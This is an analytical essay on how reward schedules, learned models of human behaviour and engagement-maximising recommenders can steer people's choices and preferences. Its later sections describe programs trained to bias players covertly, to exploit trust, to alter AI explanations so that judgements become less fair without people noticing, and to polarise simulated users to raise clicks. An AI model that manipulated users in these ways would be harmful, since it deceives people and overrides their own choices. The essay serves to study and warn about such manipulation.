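Each project or video is one data point, so the forecasts rest on 36 points in one experiment and 32 in the other, however many people took part online. The brain models explained at most a quarter of the variation in popularity. The online participants' preferences correlated only weakly with outcomes on the real websites (0.12 for the projects and 0.24 for the videos), and neither correlation was statistically significant. The 2017 study is better evidence about real-world outcomes because it forecast real funding.

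The claim that brain activity forecasts choices better than behaviour does has another weakness. The scanned volunteers decided whether to part with money for each project, while the online participants picked a favourite from each pair. Some of the volunteers' choices may have forecast poorly because the two groups faced different questions. Genevsky and colleagues reply that the brain forecasts had to predict the same online choices. That is true, but the brain signal was recorded before the volunteers decided, so the difference between the decisions might have affected it less.

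Much of this research comes from Brian Knutson's laboratory at Stanford and its collaborators, so results from elsewhere matter. In Moscow, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues scanned 22 customers of a restaurant chain as they looked at 78 dishes from a new menu (*The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, 2023). Activity in the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, had a correlation of 0.28 with the dishes' sales over the following year, accounting for about 8 per cent of the variation. The team had chosen customers who matched the chain's target audience, so the study supports the forecasting method but doesn't test whether it works for people unlike those scanned.

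Activity in the nucleus accumbens isn't always the best predictor of how a wider population will behave. The 2017 paper cites an earlier study in which activity in the medial prefrontal cortex forecast how many people called in response to health advertisements. In *Brain Activity Foreshadows Stock Price Dynamics* (2021), Stallen, Borg and Knutson showed 34 people the price charts of 14 companies and asked them after each update whether to invest. Average activity in the nucleus accumbens forecast whether the price would rise the next day. In a second experiment, with 39 new people, 14 new companies and a preregistered analysis plan, it did not. Activity in the anterior insula, which responds to arousal and uncertainty, forecast price reversals in both experiments. The nucleus accumbens result may not carry over to films or food, because share prices depend on traders trying to outwit one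 another, but it is a reason for caution about a signal that has worked on only one set of items.

Even a good forecast wouldn't reveal what the volunteers felt. Inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which neuroscientists call reverse inference, is weak if several states produce the same activity. Stallen and colleagues found that the nucleus accumbens became more active when an investment paid off, and also when a price fell after the volunteer had declined to invest. Near misses on slot machines raised activity in the ventral striatum although players found them unpleasant. A high score for a video could therefore reflect wanting, relief or surprise. This ambiguity may not matter for someone who only needs a forecast, or for software that predicts brain responses to new content without scanning anyone, but it matters a good deal for a claim that the video made people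 want something.

### Learning from rewards in 11 countries

People who disagree about films may still learn from rewards in the same way. In *Comparing experience- and description-based economic preferences across 11 countries* (2024), Anllo, Bavard and colleagues tested 561 people in Argentina, Chile, China, France, India, Iran, Israel, Japan, Morocco, Russia and the United States. Local researchers ran the sessions in each country's official language.

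Participants first learned about pairs of abstract icons by choosing between them and seeing how many points each one gave. Both icons in a pair could give the same reward, either 10 points or 1 point, but one gave it 75 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. People picked the better icon about 80 per cent of the time, whether the reward was 10 points or 1 point.

The experimenters then rearranged the pairs and stopped showing the results. In one new pair, the first icon had given 10 points a quarter of the time, an average of 2.5, and the second had given 1 point three quarters of the time, an average of 0.75. Participants chose the first icon only 33 per cent of the time. It had been the worse icon in its old pair, while the second had been the better icon in its own. People seem to have learned how each icon compared with the other icon in its pair more than how many points it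 gave.

In the learning rule V ← V + α(r − V), the reward r apparently depends on the alternatives rather than being the number of points itself. Anllo and colleagues represent this by multiplying the 10-point reward by a number ν between 0 and 1. If ν is below 0.3, the 10-point icon's learned value settles below 0.75 and the preference reverses. Estimates of ν from the learning task did not differ significantly between countries, and the poor choice appeared in all of them.

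The same participants also chose between lotteries with the prizes and odds written out. Between the equivalent options, they picked the one with the higher average payoff 60 per cent of the time. Countries differed in how far people avoided risk in these lotteries, with a typical ν of 0.28 in Chile and 0.62 in Israel. So the study could detect national differences, but it found no clear ones in how people learned from experience.

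This is stronger evidence of a common response than the brain scans provide, with some reservations. The participants were 24 on average and almost all had been to university, so they resembled one another more than their countries' populations do. The difference in learning between countries was also fairly close to the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.066), although two other statistical comparisons favoured no difference. Similar national averages can also hide large differences between individuals. Across all participants, the standard deviation around that 33 per cent was about 30 percentage points, so some people must have chosen the better icon most of the time.

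### Dopamine drugs and new compulsions

Parkinson's disease destroys dopamine neurons. Doctors treat it with levodopa or with dopamine agonists, which act on dopamine receptors directly. Some patients then develop impulse control disorders, in which they can't restrain their gambling, shopping, eating or sexual behaviour.

Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 on interviews with 3,090 patients taking Parkinson's medication in the United States and Canada. When interviewed, 13.6 per cent had at least one of four impulse control disorders, and 5 per cent had a gambling problem. NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders in patients with Parkinson disease* notes that a manufacturer supported the study.

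Impulse control disorders are much rarer in people without Parkinson's disease. *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson's disease with impulse control disorders*, a Spanish study of 613 patients and 179 other people of similar age, found them in 12.7 per cent of the patients and 1.6 per cent of the comparison group. Among the patients, the risk rose with the dose of dopamine agonists. In Luxembourg, *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder in the Luxembourg Parkinson Cohort* (Binck, Pauly and colleagues, 2020) found signs of a disorder in 15.4 per cent of 253 patients on agonists and 6.9 per cent of 217 patients not taking them. Doctors decided who took the drugs, so other differences between the groups could account for part of this gap.

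Most patients are free of these disorders at any one time, but many more develop one at some point than have one at any given moment. MDedge's *Impulse control disorders in Parkinson's patients may be higher than thought* describes a study that followed 411 patients, many of them on dopamine agonists, and found that about 45 per cent developed a disorder within five years. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation of dopamine agonist use with impulse control disorders* (Corvol, Artaud and colleagues, 2017), an abstract on the same research, links the disorders to both the dose and the length of agonist treatment, but reports no such link for levodopa. Patients who cut their agonist dose, even by more than half, still had more of these disorders than patients who had never taken an agonist. Among those who stopped, the difference was no longer statistically significant, which makes it more likely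 that the drug was the cause.

The compulsions also take different forms. In *The Parkinson's Real-World Impact Assessment (PRISM) Study*, a European survey that counted a wider range of behaviours, 23.2 per cent of patients reported binge eating, 15.1 per cent compulsive shopping, 11.7 per cent hypersexuality and 4.2 per cent pathological gambling. All of these were more common in people taking dopamine agonists than in people who had never taken them. In terms of the choice model, these drugs act on machinery that everyone has, but they can evidently strengthen the desire for food in one patient and for shopping in another.

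These figures show that changing how the reward system works can give people compulsions they didn't have before, though many people who receive similar treatment develop none. The figures can't be used to estimate the effect of a feed or a chatbot, because a drug reaches dopamine receptors whatever the patient is looking at, and it acts on a brain that the disease has already damaged.

### Why some people respond more strongly

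Personal history accounts for some of the difference. In the Spanish study, patients with compulsions were more likely to have had an impulse control disorder or an impulsive personality before the disease, and they had developed Parkinson's at a younger age. *Progress of non-motor symptoms in early-onset Parkinson's disease*, a review, adds male sex and alcoholism as risk factors. In Luxembourg, however, age at diagnosis made little difference and sex made none. Binck and colleagues identified the disorders from a single item on a general rating scale, which may have been too crude to detect such patterns.

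Findings about age among people with Parkinson's disease can't establish how teenagers and older adults in general differ. Participants in the neuroforecasting studies and the 11-country experiment were mostly in their twenties. Evidence that young adults share a common response is a poor basis for claims about 13-year-olds who use phones.

People with gambling problems may learn from rewards differently. In *Individuals with problem gambling and obsessive-compulsive disorder learn through distinct reinforcement mechanisms*, Suzuki, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 17 people with pathological gambling, 29 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 34 healthy volunteers. Everyone learned by trial and error which of two images was more likely to earn a point. The model that best fitted all three groups had two learning rates, one for results that were better than expected (α₊) and one for results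 that were worse (α₋). The gamblers had a higher α₊ and a lower α₋ than the healthy volunteers, meaning they learned more from better-than-expected results and less from worse-than-expected ones.

A small calculation shows why this could matter. If a machine pays 1 with probability p and otherwise pays nothing, the learned value V tends to settle around

V = pα₊ / (pα₊ + (1 − p)α₋)

With equal learning rates, V equals p, so a machine that pays one time in ten gets a value of 0.1. If, for example, α₊ is 0.4 and α₋ is 0.1, V is about 0.31. The player would expect about three times what the machine pays, and further play wouldn't correct the mistake.

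The study included only 17 gamblers, and simpler analyses of their choices found no reliable difference from the healthy group. The gamblers' learning rates also looked normal when the task was to avoid losing points. Because the study compared the groups at only one point in time, it can't show whether lopsided learning led people to gamble or resulted from years of gambling. The people with obsessive-compulsive disorder also learned less from disappointments, so that trait alone doesn't distinguish gamblers.

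Sensitivity to cues varies too, at least in animals. When a lever signals that food is about to arrive in a dish, some rats approach and gnaw the lever while others go straight to the dish. Both groups have learned that the lever predicts food, but only the rats that gnaw it find the lever itself attractive. If people differ similarly, two users could learn equally well that a red badge means a new message, but only one would find the badge hard to ignore. It is less clear that people fall into such distinct types.

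### A common tendency and a sensitive minority

A response can be shared in the sense that a population's average changes predictably, even if most people in it hardly change. Suppose a change to an app raises average use among 1,000 people by three minutes a day. Each person may be using it for three more minutes, or 50 people may be using it for an extra hour while the other 950 use it as much as before. A company that looks only at the average can't tell these cases apart, although the second could involve serious harm.

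The Parkinson's studies look more like the second case, and they suggest that the affected group can grow. About one patient in seven was affected at a single interview in one study, compared with nearly half over five years of follow-up in another. Circumstances such as loneliness might also enlarge the affected group for other products. So even if most people are unaffected in any given month, the number eventually affected may be higher than that suggests.

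The first link therefore holds in a limited form. The evidence for common tastes is a weak signal that appears after averaging brain responses from dozens of people, and it leaves most of the variation in popularity unexplained. The evidence for a common way of learning is better, although people differ in how strongly they learn from good and bad results. Software that records each person's clicks may not need common tastes, because it can find what attracts a user from that user's history and then rely on people's shared tendency to repeat what has been rewarded.

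## Training a machine to steer choices through rewards

If people tend to repeat choices that were rewarded, software that controls the rewards might be able to steer what they choose. Researchers have tested this with a game in which a person repeatedly picks one of two options while a computer controls when each option gives a reward. The game has none of the content that makes a feed or a chatbot attractive, so it isolates the effect of the rewards and their timing.

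### The choice engineering competition

In *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, Dan and Loewenstein (2019) invited other researchers to compete at steering people in this game. Each participant would make 100 choices and learn after each one whether it had earned a reward, but not whether the other option would have earned one. Competitors decided which trials would carry a reward for each option, but they had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each. Without that rule the task would be trivial, since a competitor could always reward one option and never the other. The score, called the bias, was the percentage of choices that went to a target option, so 50 per cent meant no effect.

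Dan and Loewenstein wanted to compare two ways of designing a reward schedule. A "choice architect" works from a general psychological principle. If first impressions matter most, for example, the target's rewards should come at the start and the other option's at the end. A "choice engineer" uses a mathematical model that predicts each choice from the person's earlier choices and rewards, then searches for the schedule that shifts the model's choices the most toward the target. About 6 × 10⁴⁶ fixed schedules obey the 25-reward rule. Researchers could test only a tiny fraction of them on people, but a computer can search for good ones using simulated players.

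Dan and Loewenstein's own demonstration used players simulated with Q-learning, a standard model that applies the prediction-error learning rule to each option separately and usually picks the option with the higher learned value. The first-impressions schedule produced a bias of 55 per cent. A fixed schedule optimised for Q-learning produced 64 per cent, and a program that adjusted the rewards after each choice produced 70 per cent. When the schedules were optimised for a different model, the bias fell to 53 per cent for the fixed schedule and 52 per cent for the adjustable one. Both did worse than the first-impressions schedule, which was based on a rule of thumb. It was unclear whether any existing model described real people well enough to avoid this problem.

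The competition had a static track for fixed schedules and a dynamic track for programs that responded to each choice. The organisers recruited 3,521 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and paid them 40 cents each, plus one cent per reward. Each person faced one schedule, and the organisers assigned more people to the schedules that were doing well.

Dan, Loewenstein and Ori Plonsky published the outcome in *Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models* (2025) and concluded that choice engineering was the most successful approach. According to Technion UK's *Beyond intuition* (2025), the best schedule used a model called CATIE (Contingent Average, Trend, Inertia and Exploration), which Plonsky had designed with Ido Erev. The model combines several tendencies, such as repeating the previous choice and following recent trends. Technion UK reports that the CATIE schedule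 significantly outperformed those based on Q-learning or on intuition alone, but doesn't give the margin.

Results from a rival team suggest that the winning model led the best intuitive static schedule by only about one percentage point. *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns* (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025) reports that the team's program, based on a hunch about psychology, beat every other entry in both tracks with a bias of 69.8 per cent. Their program was in the dynamic track, so this is consistent with CATIE's reported win if CATIE won the static track, which seems likely. The team's comparisons put the best static schedule about five points lower, at roughly 65 per cent. *Behind RaCaS*, an account by one of the designers, says that their own best static schedule, also intuitive, reached about 64 per cent and didn't differ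 significantly from the winner of that track. The winning model may well have beaten intuitive schedules as a group.

### Steering with a predictable pattern

Shani-Narkiss and colleagues called their program RaCaS, for "Regularity as Carrot and Stick". When they tested earlier schedules on colleagues, people kept saying they had worked out the logic. The team guessed that finding a pattern might be rewarding in itself. RaCaS therefore rewarded every second choice of the target at first, then every third, fourth and fifth, before returning to every fourth and third. If the participant tried the other option, the pattern stopped until they had committed to the target again. The program placed the other option's rewards on trials where the target was also due to give a reward, when the participant was unlikely to switch, and left any remaining rewards until the end.

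RaCaS kept giving rewards throughout the game, so its success with a predictable pattern doesn't contradict the evidence that irregular rewards slow extinction. It is uncertain whether the pattern itself attracted people, because the team did not compare RaCaS with a version that hid the other option's rewards equally well but gave irregular rewards for choosing the target. They acknowledge that a feeling of control or a dislike of risk could also explain the preference.

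The 262 people who faced RaCaS won about 25 rewards on average, no more than they would have by choosing at random. Those who divided their choices fairly evenly won 28, compared with 24.6 for the rest. The reported effect size implies that the bias varied between people with a standard deviation of about 17 percentage points, so some participants must have shown little bias or preferred the other option.

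### Training a program against an imitation of people

The designers of RaCaS had to think of the weakness they exploited. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used the same game to test whether a machine could find such weaknesses by itself. The method has three steps.

The first step is to build an imitation of human players. The team trained a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information forward from one trial to the next, on the choices of 484 people who had played the game under ordinary schedules. After each trial the network takes in the last choice and whether it paid, updates its internal state, and gives a probability for each option. Training adjusts the network's weights Θ to reduce

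L(Θ) = −Σ log π(a)

where π(a) is the probability that the network gave to the choice the person actually made, and the sum covers every choice by every person. A choice to which the network gave a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the total, while one to which it gave 0.1 adds about 2.3, so confident mistakes are costly. The researchers didn't have to specify any theory of learning. The finished imitation was also very small: Dezfouli and colleagues found that 10 cells in the recurrent layer were enough for this game.

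In the second step, a separate program learns to steer the imitation. Before each trial, it decides whether to place a reward on the target, on the other option, on both or on neither. It bases this decision on the imitation's internal state, the probabilities of the imitation's next choice, the trial number and the number of rewards already placed. The program gets a point whenever the imitation picks the target. Reinforcement learning favours decisions that lead to the most points over a whole game, so the program can learn to give up some influence now for more later. The software ensures that each option gets exactly 25 rewards by blocking any beyond the 25th and placing any that remain as the trials run out.

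This training takes far more games than people could play. The team tried 18 combinations of settings, trained each for up to 900,000 steps, and tested the results in 2,000 simulated games at a time. The imitation stood in for people, so the only human data the team needed beforehand were records of ordinary play.

In the third step, a real person makes the choices instead of the imitation. The imitation follows those choices, so its internal state summarises what the person has experienced, and the steering program uses this state to place the next rewards. In a test with 157 new participants from Mechanical Turk, people chose the target 70 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected if they had chosen the options equally. The program had reached 76.4 per cent against the imitation.

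Dezfouli and colleagues suggest that part of this gap arose because the new participants came from a different pool. The imitation may also be less accurate in the situations a steering program tends to create, because they rarely arise in ordinary play. If an experiment misses its target, they propose retraining the imitation on people's responses to the steering and repeating the process.

The trained program and RaCaS produced almost exactly the same bias in the same game, but in separate experiments, so the comparison is only rough. The result doesn't show that a machine steers people better than a clever designer. But training the program did not require an idea about psychology, and the researchers could apply the same procedure to other tasks.

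### How equal rewards can look unequal

The steering works because participants see only the outcome of the option they choose, so they don't notice a reward on the other option. Suppose the program places all 25 of the target's rewards on trials where the person has a 0.8 chance of choosing the target. The person will collect about 25 × 0.8 = 20 of them. If it places the other option's 25 rewards on trials where the person has only a 0.2 chance of choosing that option, the person will collect about 25 × 0.2 = 5.

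The table shows how this would look to someone who chose the target 70 times. The numbers are illustrative.

| | Target | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards placed | 25 | 25 |
| Chance of choosing the option on those trials | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Rewards collected | 20 | 5 |
| Times chosen | 70 | 30 |
| Share of choices that paid | 29% | 17% |

If the person had chosen at random, each option would have given a reward 25 per cent of the times it was chosen. Instead, they have found that the target gives rewards much more often, so they reasonably prefer it. The program has manipulated the evidence, and the person has formed the preference through the ordinary learning rule. The stronger the preference becomes, the easier it is to hide the other option's rewards, which strengthens the preference further. The person still collects 25 rewards, the same as someone choosing at random, and so has no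 obvious sign that anything is wrong.

Dezfouli and colleagues examined simulated games to see what the program had learned. In one, it began with a run of rewards on the target. Once the imitation was consistently choosing the target, the program used up the other option's rewards while they were unlikely to be noticed, and rewarded the target only some of the time. This saved rewards for later and barely affected the choices. If the imitation started choosing the other option, the program briefly rewarded the target more often to bring it back.

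Another simulated player tended to alternate. After trying the other option without success, it usually returned to the target on the next trial. The program learned to put a reward on the other option just as the player went back to the target.

### Why steering depends on the right model

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained a steering program against an imitation of simulated Q-learners, then swapped the two steering programs. All the players in the table are simulated.

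| Program trained to steer | Imitation of people | Imitation of Q-learners |
|---|---|---|
| People | 76.4% | 55.2% |
| Q-learners | 58.1% | 73.8% |

Each program lost most of its effect on the type of learner it hadn't trained against, because the two programs had learned different tactics. In the first half of the game, the program for Q-learners placed only a few rewards on the target and none on the other option. That was enough to keep the target's share of choices at around 70 to 80 per cent, because the other option's learned value stayed low when it had never given a reward. Near the end, the program gave out the other option's rewards and increased the target's rewards to offset them.

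Real people don't learn quite as Q-learning models do. An earlier paper by Dezfouli and others, *Models that learn how humans learn*, found that people's choices in a decision task were largely inconsistent with these models. Technion UK also reports that in the competition, schedules based on Q-learning did significantly worse with real participants than the CATIE schedule.

The successful transfer between people is more informative because transfer between learner types was poor. The team trained its program on an imitation of one group, then used it to steer a different group, with no information about the new players except their choices in the game. The result adds to the evidence from 11 countries that people learn from rewards in similar ways. Like that evidence, though, it concerns averages, and both groups were online workers.

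### Inducing mistakes

In the second task, participants saw 350 shapes and had to press the space bar for "go" shapes, which made up 90 per cent of trials, and hold back for "no-go" shapes. They did not choose between rewards. Psychologists use this task to measure response inhibition, the ability to stop an action that has become routine. The steering program could change only the order of the shapes, and it received no information about the participant's responses.

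Dezfouli and colleagues trained the imitation on 770 people who had seen the shapes in random order. When they tested the program on another 139 people, these participants averaged 11.7 errors in 350 trials, compared with 9.5 under random order, an increase of about 23 per cent. Both averages exclude anyone who made 32 or more errors, so the results apply to fairly attentive people.

The program had learned to place more no-go shapes towards the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes. It couldn't put them all there, because a cluster of no-go shapes would have made people alert. The effect was small, but it came from the order of the shapes alone, without rewards to manipulate or feedback about the person.

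### Exploiting trust and producing fairness

The third task was a trust game with 10 rounds. In each round, a human "investor" received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could send any number of them to a "trustee". The experimenter tripled whatever the investor sent. The trustee, played by the program, then returned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the tripled amount.

The team first recorded how 232 people invested when the repayments were random. Most people invested more after a generous repayment. The team used these records to build a model that imitated the investors, then trained two programs to steer the model's choices. One program scored points for every unit it kept. The other lost points at the end of the game in proportion to the gap between the two players' total earnings.

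In games with 209 people, the selfish program earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then cut its repayments sharply and repaid nothing in the last round. If someone invested very little early on, the program returned as much as 75 per cent to encourage a larger investment.

The fair program, tested with 155 people, left a significantly smaller gap between the players' earnings than either the random trustee or the selfish program. When a person invests 10 units, they keep 10 and the trustee receives 30, so a repayment of 10 leaves both with 20. If the person invests less than 5 units, no repayment can make their earnings equal for that round. The program therefore repaid generously at first to encourage larger investments, which it could later divide more evenly.

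A random trustee is easy to beat, and Dezfouli and colleagues didn't compare their programs with a simple rule, such as always returning a third of the tripled amount. The benefit of training a neural network for this game is therefore uncertain. The result does show that the same model of human behaviour can serve opposite goals. The two programs differed in what earned them points, and in the early rounds a person playing with the selfish one might have had good reason to think it generous.

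### Limits of the laboratory games

In the two-option game, a poor choice cost a participant at most one cent, and the difference between the evenly divided RaCaS players and the others was about three and a half cents. People might check their assumptions more carefully if they could lose a month's rent. They might be less careful with a feed, where no single swipe seems to matter.

None of these experiments measured a preference shift. Each game lasted a single session, and the researchers didn't test whether participants still preferred the target once the program stopped controlling the rewards. They could easily have checked by letting people continue under an ordinary reward schedule or by inviting them back a week later. A preference for the left-hand square also isn't much like a desire, let alone a value, because participants wanted the money and the program influenced their beliefs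 about where to find it.

It is also unclear whether participants noticed that they were being steered. Shani-Narkiss and colleagues suggest asking future participants whether they felt in control and whether they could reproduce the pattern, but the competition didn't collect such reports. Dezfouli and colleagues don't report asking their participants whether they had noticed anything. Someone who knew that the computer was choosing when to give rewards might have explored the other option more, and showing both outcomes after each choice would reveal the hidden rewards.

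Participants also had little freedom to leave. They had accepted a paid task with a fixed length and had to choose one of two options on every trial. A person using an app can close it, so software that steers people must also keep them using it. In another respect the games were harder for the machine than real life, because the program had to place as many rewards on the option it was steering people away from as on the target, which a company wouldn't have to do. So a bias of 70 per cent could overstate or understate how far a commercial system could move people.

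### Steering judgements with a model of behaviour

Later work applied a learned model of human behaviour to decisions closer to real work. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied people who make a judgement after seeing an AI system's recommendation and an explanation that scores how much each piece of information contributed to the recommendation. Across four tasks, participants judged whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a text was biased, and whether a text contained toxic language.

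Li and Yin recorded the decisions of 272 people and trained a small neural network to predict a decision from the case, the recommendation and the explanation. Its predictions were correct 65 to 79 per cent of the time, depending on the task. They then chose the decision they wanted and had a computer gradually adjust the scores in the explanation until the network predicted that decision. The recommendation stayed the same, and the altered scores still had to support it overall.

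The harmful version aimed to make people's judgements less fair to particular groups, for example by encouraging them to predict reoffending for Black defendants and not for white ones. With 310 new participants, the altered explanations significantly increased unfairness in three of the four tasks, compared with two standard kinds of explanation. In each of those three tasks, the increase was significant on only one of two measures, which were based on false positives and false negatives. A helpful version, which aimed to make people accept good recommendations and reject bad ones, significantly improved accuracy in three tasks. The exception was the toxic language task, where people were already right more than 80 per cent of the time.

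Unlike the earlier experiments, this one asked participants what they thought of the material used to steer them. People rated the altered explanations about as transparent, useful and trustworthy as the ordinary ones. Li and Yin conclude that people generally fail to detect the manipulation. The ratings make this plausible, but asking people to pick out the altered explanations would provide stronger evidence.

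The study changed the information people used to make a judgement rather than training them with rewards. It therefore supports the general method of learning a model of people and then searching for inputs that change its predictions, but adds no evidence about the reward system. Influence also doesn't always require a specially trained model. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial in which 233 people discussed financial and emotional decisions with AI systems. Systems with a simple manipulative objective swayed people's decisions about as effectively as systems that also used established psychological strategies.

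## How maximising engagement can change what users want

In the laboratory games, researchers chose which option the programs would steer players towards. The engineers who build a feed usually set a different target, such as clicks or viewing time, and may not care what users like. A recommender system, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, could still change users' tastes if the new tastes bring more clicks and the training method favours whatever brings more clicks.

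### How a recommender system works

A large platform may hold hundreds of millions of items, too many to assess in detail each time someone opens the app. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, describe the usual solution, in which one model retrieves a manageable set of candidates and another ranks them. X (formerly Twitter) draws the candidates for its "For You" feed from accounts the user follows and from a search of posts elsewhere on the platform.

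For each candidate, the ranking model predicts how likely the user is to react in various ways, such as liking the post or replying to it. The system then multiplies each probability p by a weight w, which reflects how much the company values that reaction, and adds up the results:

score = Σ wᵢpᵢ

X released code for its current feed on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and the documentation describes a weighted combination of this kind. *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives some of the weights from an earlier release. In 2023, a like counted for half as much as a retweet and a reply for 27 times as much. The probabilities below are invented to show the effect.

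| Reaction | Weight | Probability for post 1 | Probability for post 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 4% |
| Retweet | 1 | 1% | 0.5% |
| Reply | 27 | 0.5% | 2% |
| Score | | 0.195 | 0.565 |

Post 2 ranks higher although the user is less likely to like or share it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* points out that the formula also gave a high weight to negative feedback, such as clicking "not interested". Platforms change their weights often.

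The user then reacts to some posts and ignores others, and the company adds a record of this behaviour to the data for the next round of training. The recommender therefore learns from reactions that its earlier choices may have influenced.

*GenRec* (Li, Houthooft and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer design that Netflix has tested. It turns a member's viewing history into text, feeds the text to a language model, and scores the whole catalogue in one pass. Netflix updates the underlying language model infrequently but retrains the ranking stage more often. This extra training improved ranking accuracy by 35 to 50 per cent when the language model had just been updated and by about 80 per cent two weeks later. The gain was larger after two weeks because members' interests and the popular titles had changed.

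Netflix also tries to reward more than the next click. Separate models estimate how strongly a piece of viewing is associated with later outcomes, such as return visits, exploring more of the catalogue and continued use. The ranker's training then minimises, in simplified form,

L = −Σ v log p

where p is the probability that the ranker gave to the title the member actually watched, and v is the value of that viewing according to the other models. A record with a v of 2 counts twice as much as a record with a v of 1. Li and colleagues present this as a way to serve members' long-term satisfaction, and they mention too much binge-watching as something it can correct. But the measure is still a forecast of behaviour, and people can return to a product for reasons other than satisfaction.

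### Finding tastes and changing them

A recommender can get more clicks by finding what already attracts a user, or by changing the user so that they click more. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, explain that changing users can benefit even a system judged only on the accuracy of its predictions, because it scores better if its users become easier to predict. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, note that some tastes are also easier to serve because a platform may have more content for them, and that strong tastes can produce more engagement than mild ones.

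The mix of users can also change while each user stays the same. Krueger and colleagues give the example of a news outlet whose inflammatory articles appeal to people with extreme views and alienate moderates. Its average reader becomes more extreme, although nobody has changed their mind. A platform's overall figures therefore can't show whether it has changed what any individual user wants.

A recommender can get more clicks by changing what a user wants if it has enough rounds. Suppose she clicks on topic A 60 per cent of the time and on topic B 40 per cent of the time. If the recommender shows her B ten times, her interest in it grows, slowly at first, until she clicks on it 90 per cent of the time. She clicks on about five of those ten showings. Over N rounds, always showing A brings 0.6N clicks, while always showing B brings about 5 + 0.9(N − 10) if N is at least 10. Showing B therefore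 brings more clicks once N reaches about 14.

| Rounds | Clicks from always showing A | Clicks from always showing B |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 13 | 7.8 | 7.7 |
| 14 | 8.4 | 8.6 |
| 30 | 18 | 23 |
| 100 | 60 | 86 |

The planning horizon decides which policy wins. A system that looks ten rounds ahead should show A, and one that looks 14 or more rounds ahead should show B. Reinforcement learning usually sets the horizon through γ, the discount on later rewards. If the rounds continue indefinitely and each of the first ten showings of B counts as half a click, B wins when

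0.5(1 − γ¹⁰) + 0.9γ¹⁰ > 0.6

which requires a γ above about 0.87. Researchers call a system with a γ of 0 myopic, because it considers only the immediate reward. It would always show A.

The recommender can learn the advantage of B from data in which repeated showings of B tend to precede more clicks, without any concept of taste. The calculation can't determine whether the change is bad for the user. She may be delighted to have discovered astronomy, and it is a separate question whether her earlier or current preferences should count.

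A system might never learn to change what users want, even if doing so would increase the reward it receives in training. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) calls a behaviour's ability to increase this reward an incentive, and points out that a system may fail to act on an incentive if it has too little data, training or capacity. Researchers have used simulated users to find out when recommenders do act on the incentive to change users.

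### Selection can make up for a short horizon

One way to try to remove the incentive is to make the recommender myopic. Krueger and colleagues tested this idea with a simple game in which a program repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate with its future self. If it cooperates, it loses half a point now but gains a full point in the next round. A program trained only on the current round's reward should never cooperate, and with ordinary training the programs almost never did.

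The team then trained many such programs in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly changed the copies' settings. This method is called population-based training. When the population was large, the programs often learned to cooperate. Each program still learned without taking the future into account, but selection favoured programs that had created good conditions for themselves.

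Myopia also failed without selection. In three of five runs, a simple myopic learner trained this way kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. It tended to repeat its last action, so when it cooperated, it was usually also receiving the benefit of having cooperated the round before. It wrongly attributed that benefit to its current choice.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news site. The recommender, a small neural network, predicts which type of article a visitor will click on and places one at the top of the page. The simulated visitors always become more interested in the type of article at the top, and they visit more often if that article interests them and less often if it doesn't.

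The team ran the simulation 20 times with ordinary training and 20 times with a population of 20 recommenders, selected for accuracy every ten steps. With selection, predictions became accurate sooner, and visitors' interests changed faster and further. The mix of visitors also changed faster, and typically only one type remained after a few hundred steps. Among recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy, those trained with selection changed visitors more than equally accurate ones trained without it. At low accuracy, recommenders trained with selection changed visitors less, perhaps because weak recommenders couldn't yet benefit from doing so.

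Krueger and colleagues wrote drift into the rules, so visitors' interests would have drifted under any recommender. They found that selection can increase the drift even when the stated target stays the same. They tried to prevent this by rotating recommenders through different copies of the site, so that no recommender would benefit for long from visitors it had changed. This worked well in the simple game but not on the news site.

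### A recommender that learns to polarise

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, gave their recommender a long horizon from the start. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and was rewarded for clicks. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40 per cent chance of clicking on a left-wing item and a 10 per cent chance for each of the other two kinds. The training population also included a moderate left user, a centrist, and two right-wing users who mirrored the left-wing ones.

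The simulation assumes that seeing content from the opposing side makes partisans more likely to click on content from their own side, up to a limit of 75 per cent. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, but they call their version greatly simplified.

The recommender learned through Q-learning, which in a problem this small is certain to approach the best possible policy if it trains for long enough. With left-wing users, it began by showing mostly centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leanings. In roughly the second quarter of the sequence it switched to mainly right-wing items, even though these users seldom clicked on them. In the second half it showed mostly left-wing items, which the users had become more likely to click on. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The centrist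 user, whom the rule for partisans didn't affect, mostly got items that matched their original preferences. The recommender also used the switching strategy on several types of user that hadn't appeared in training.

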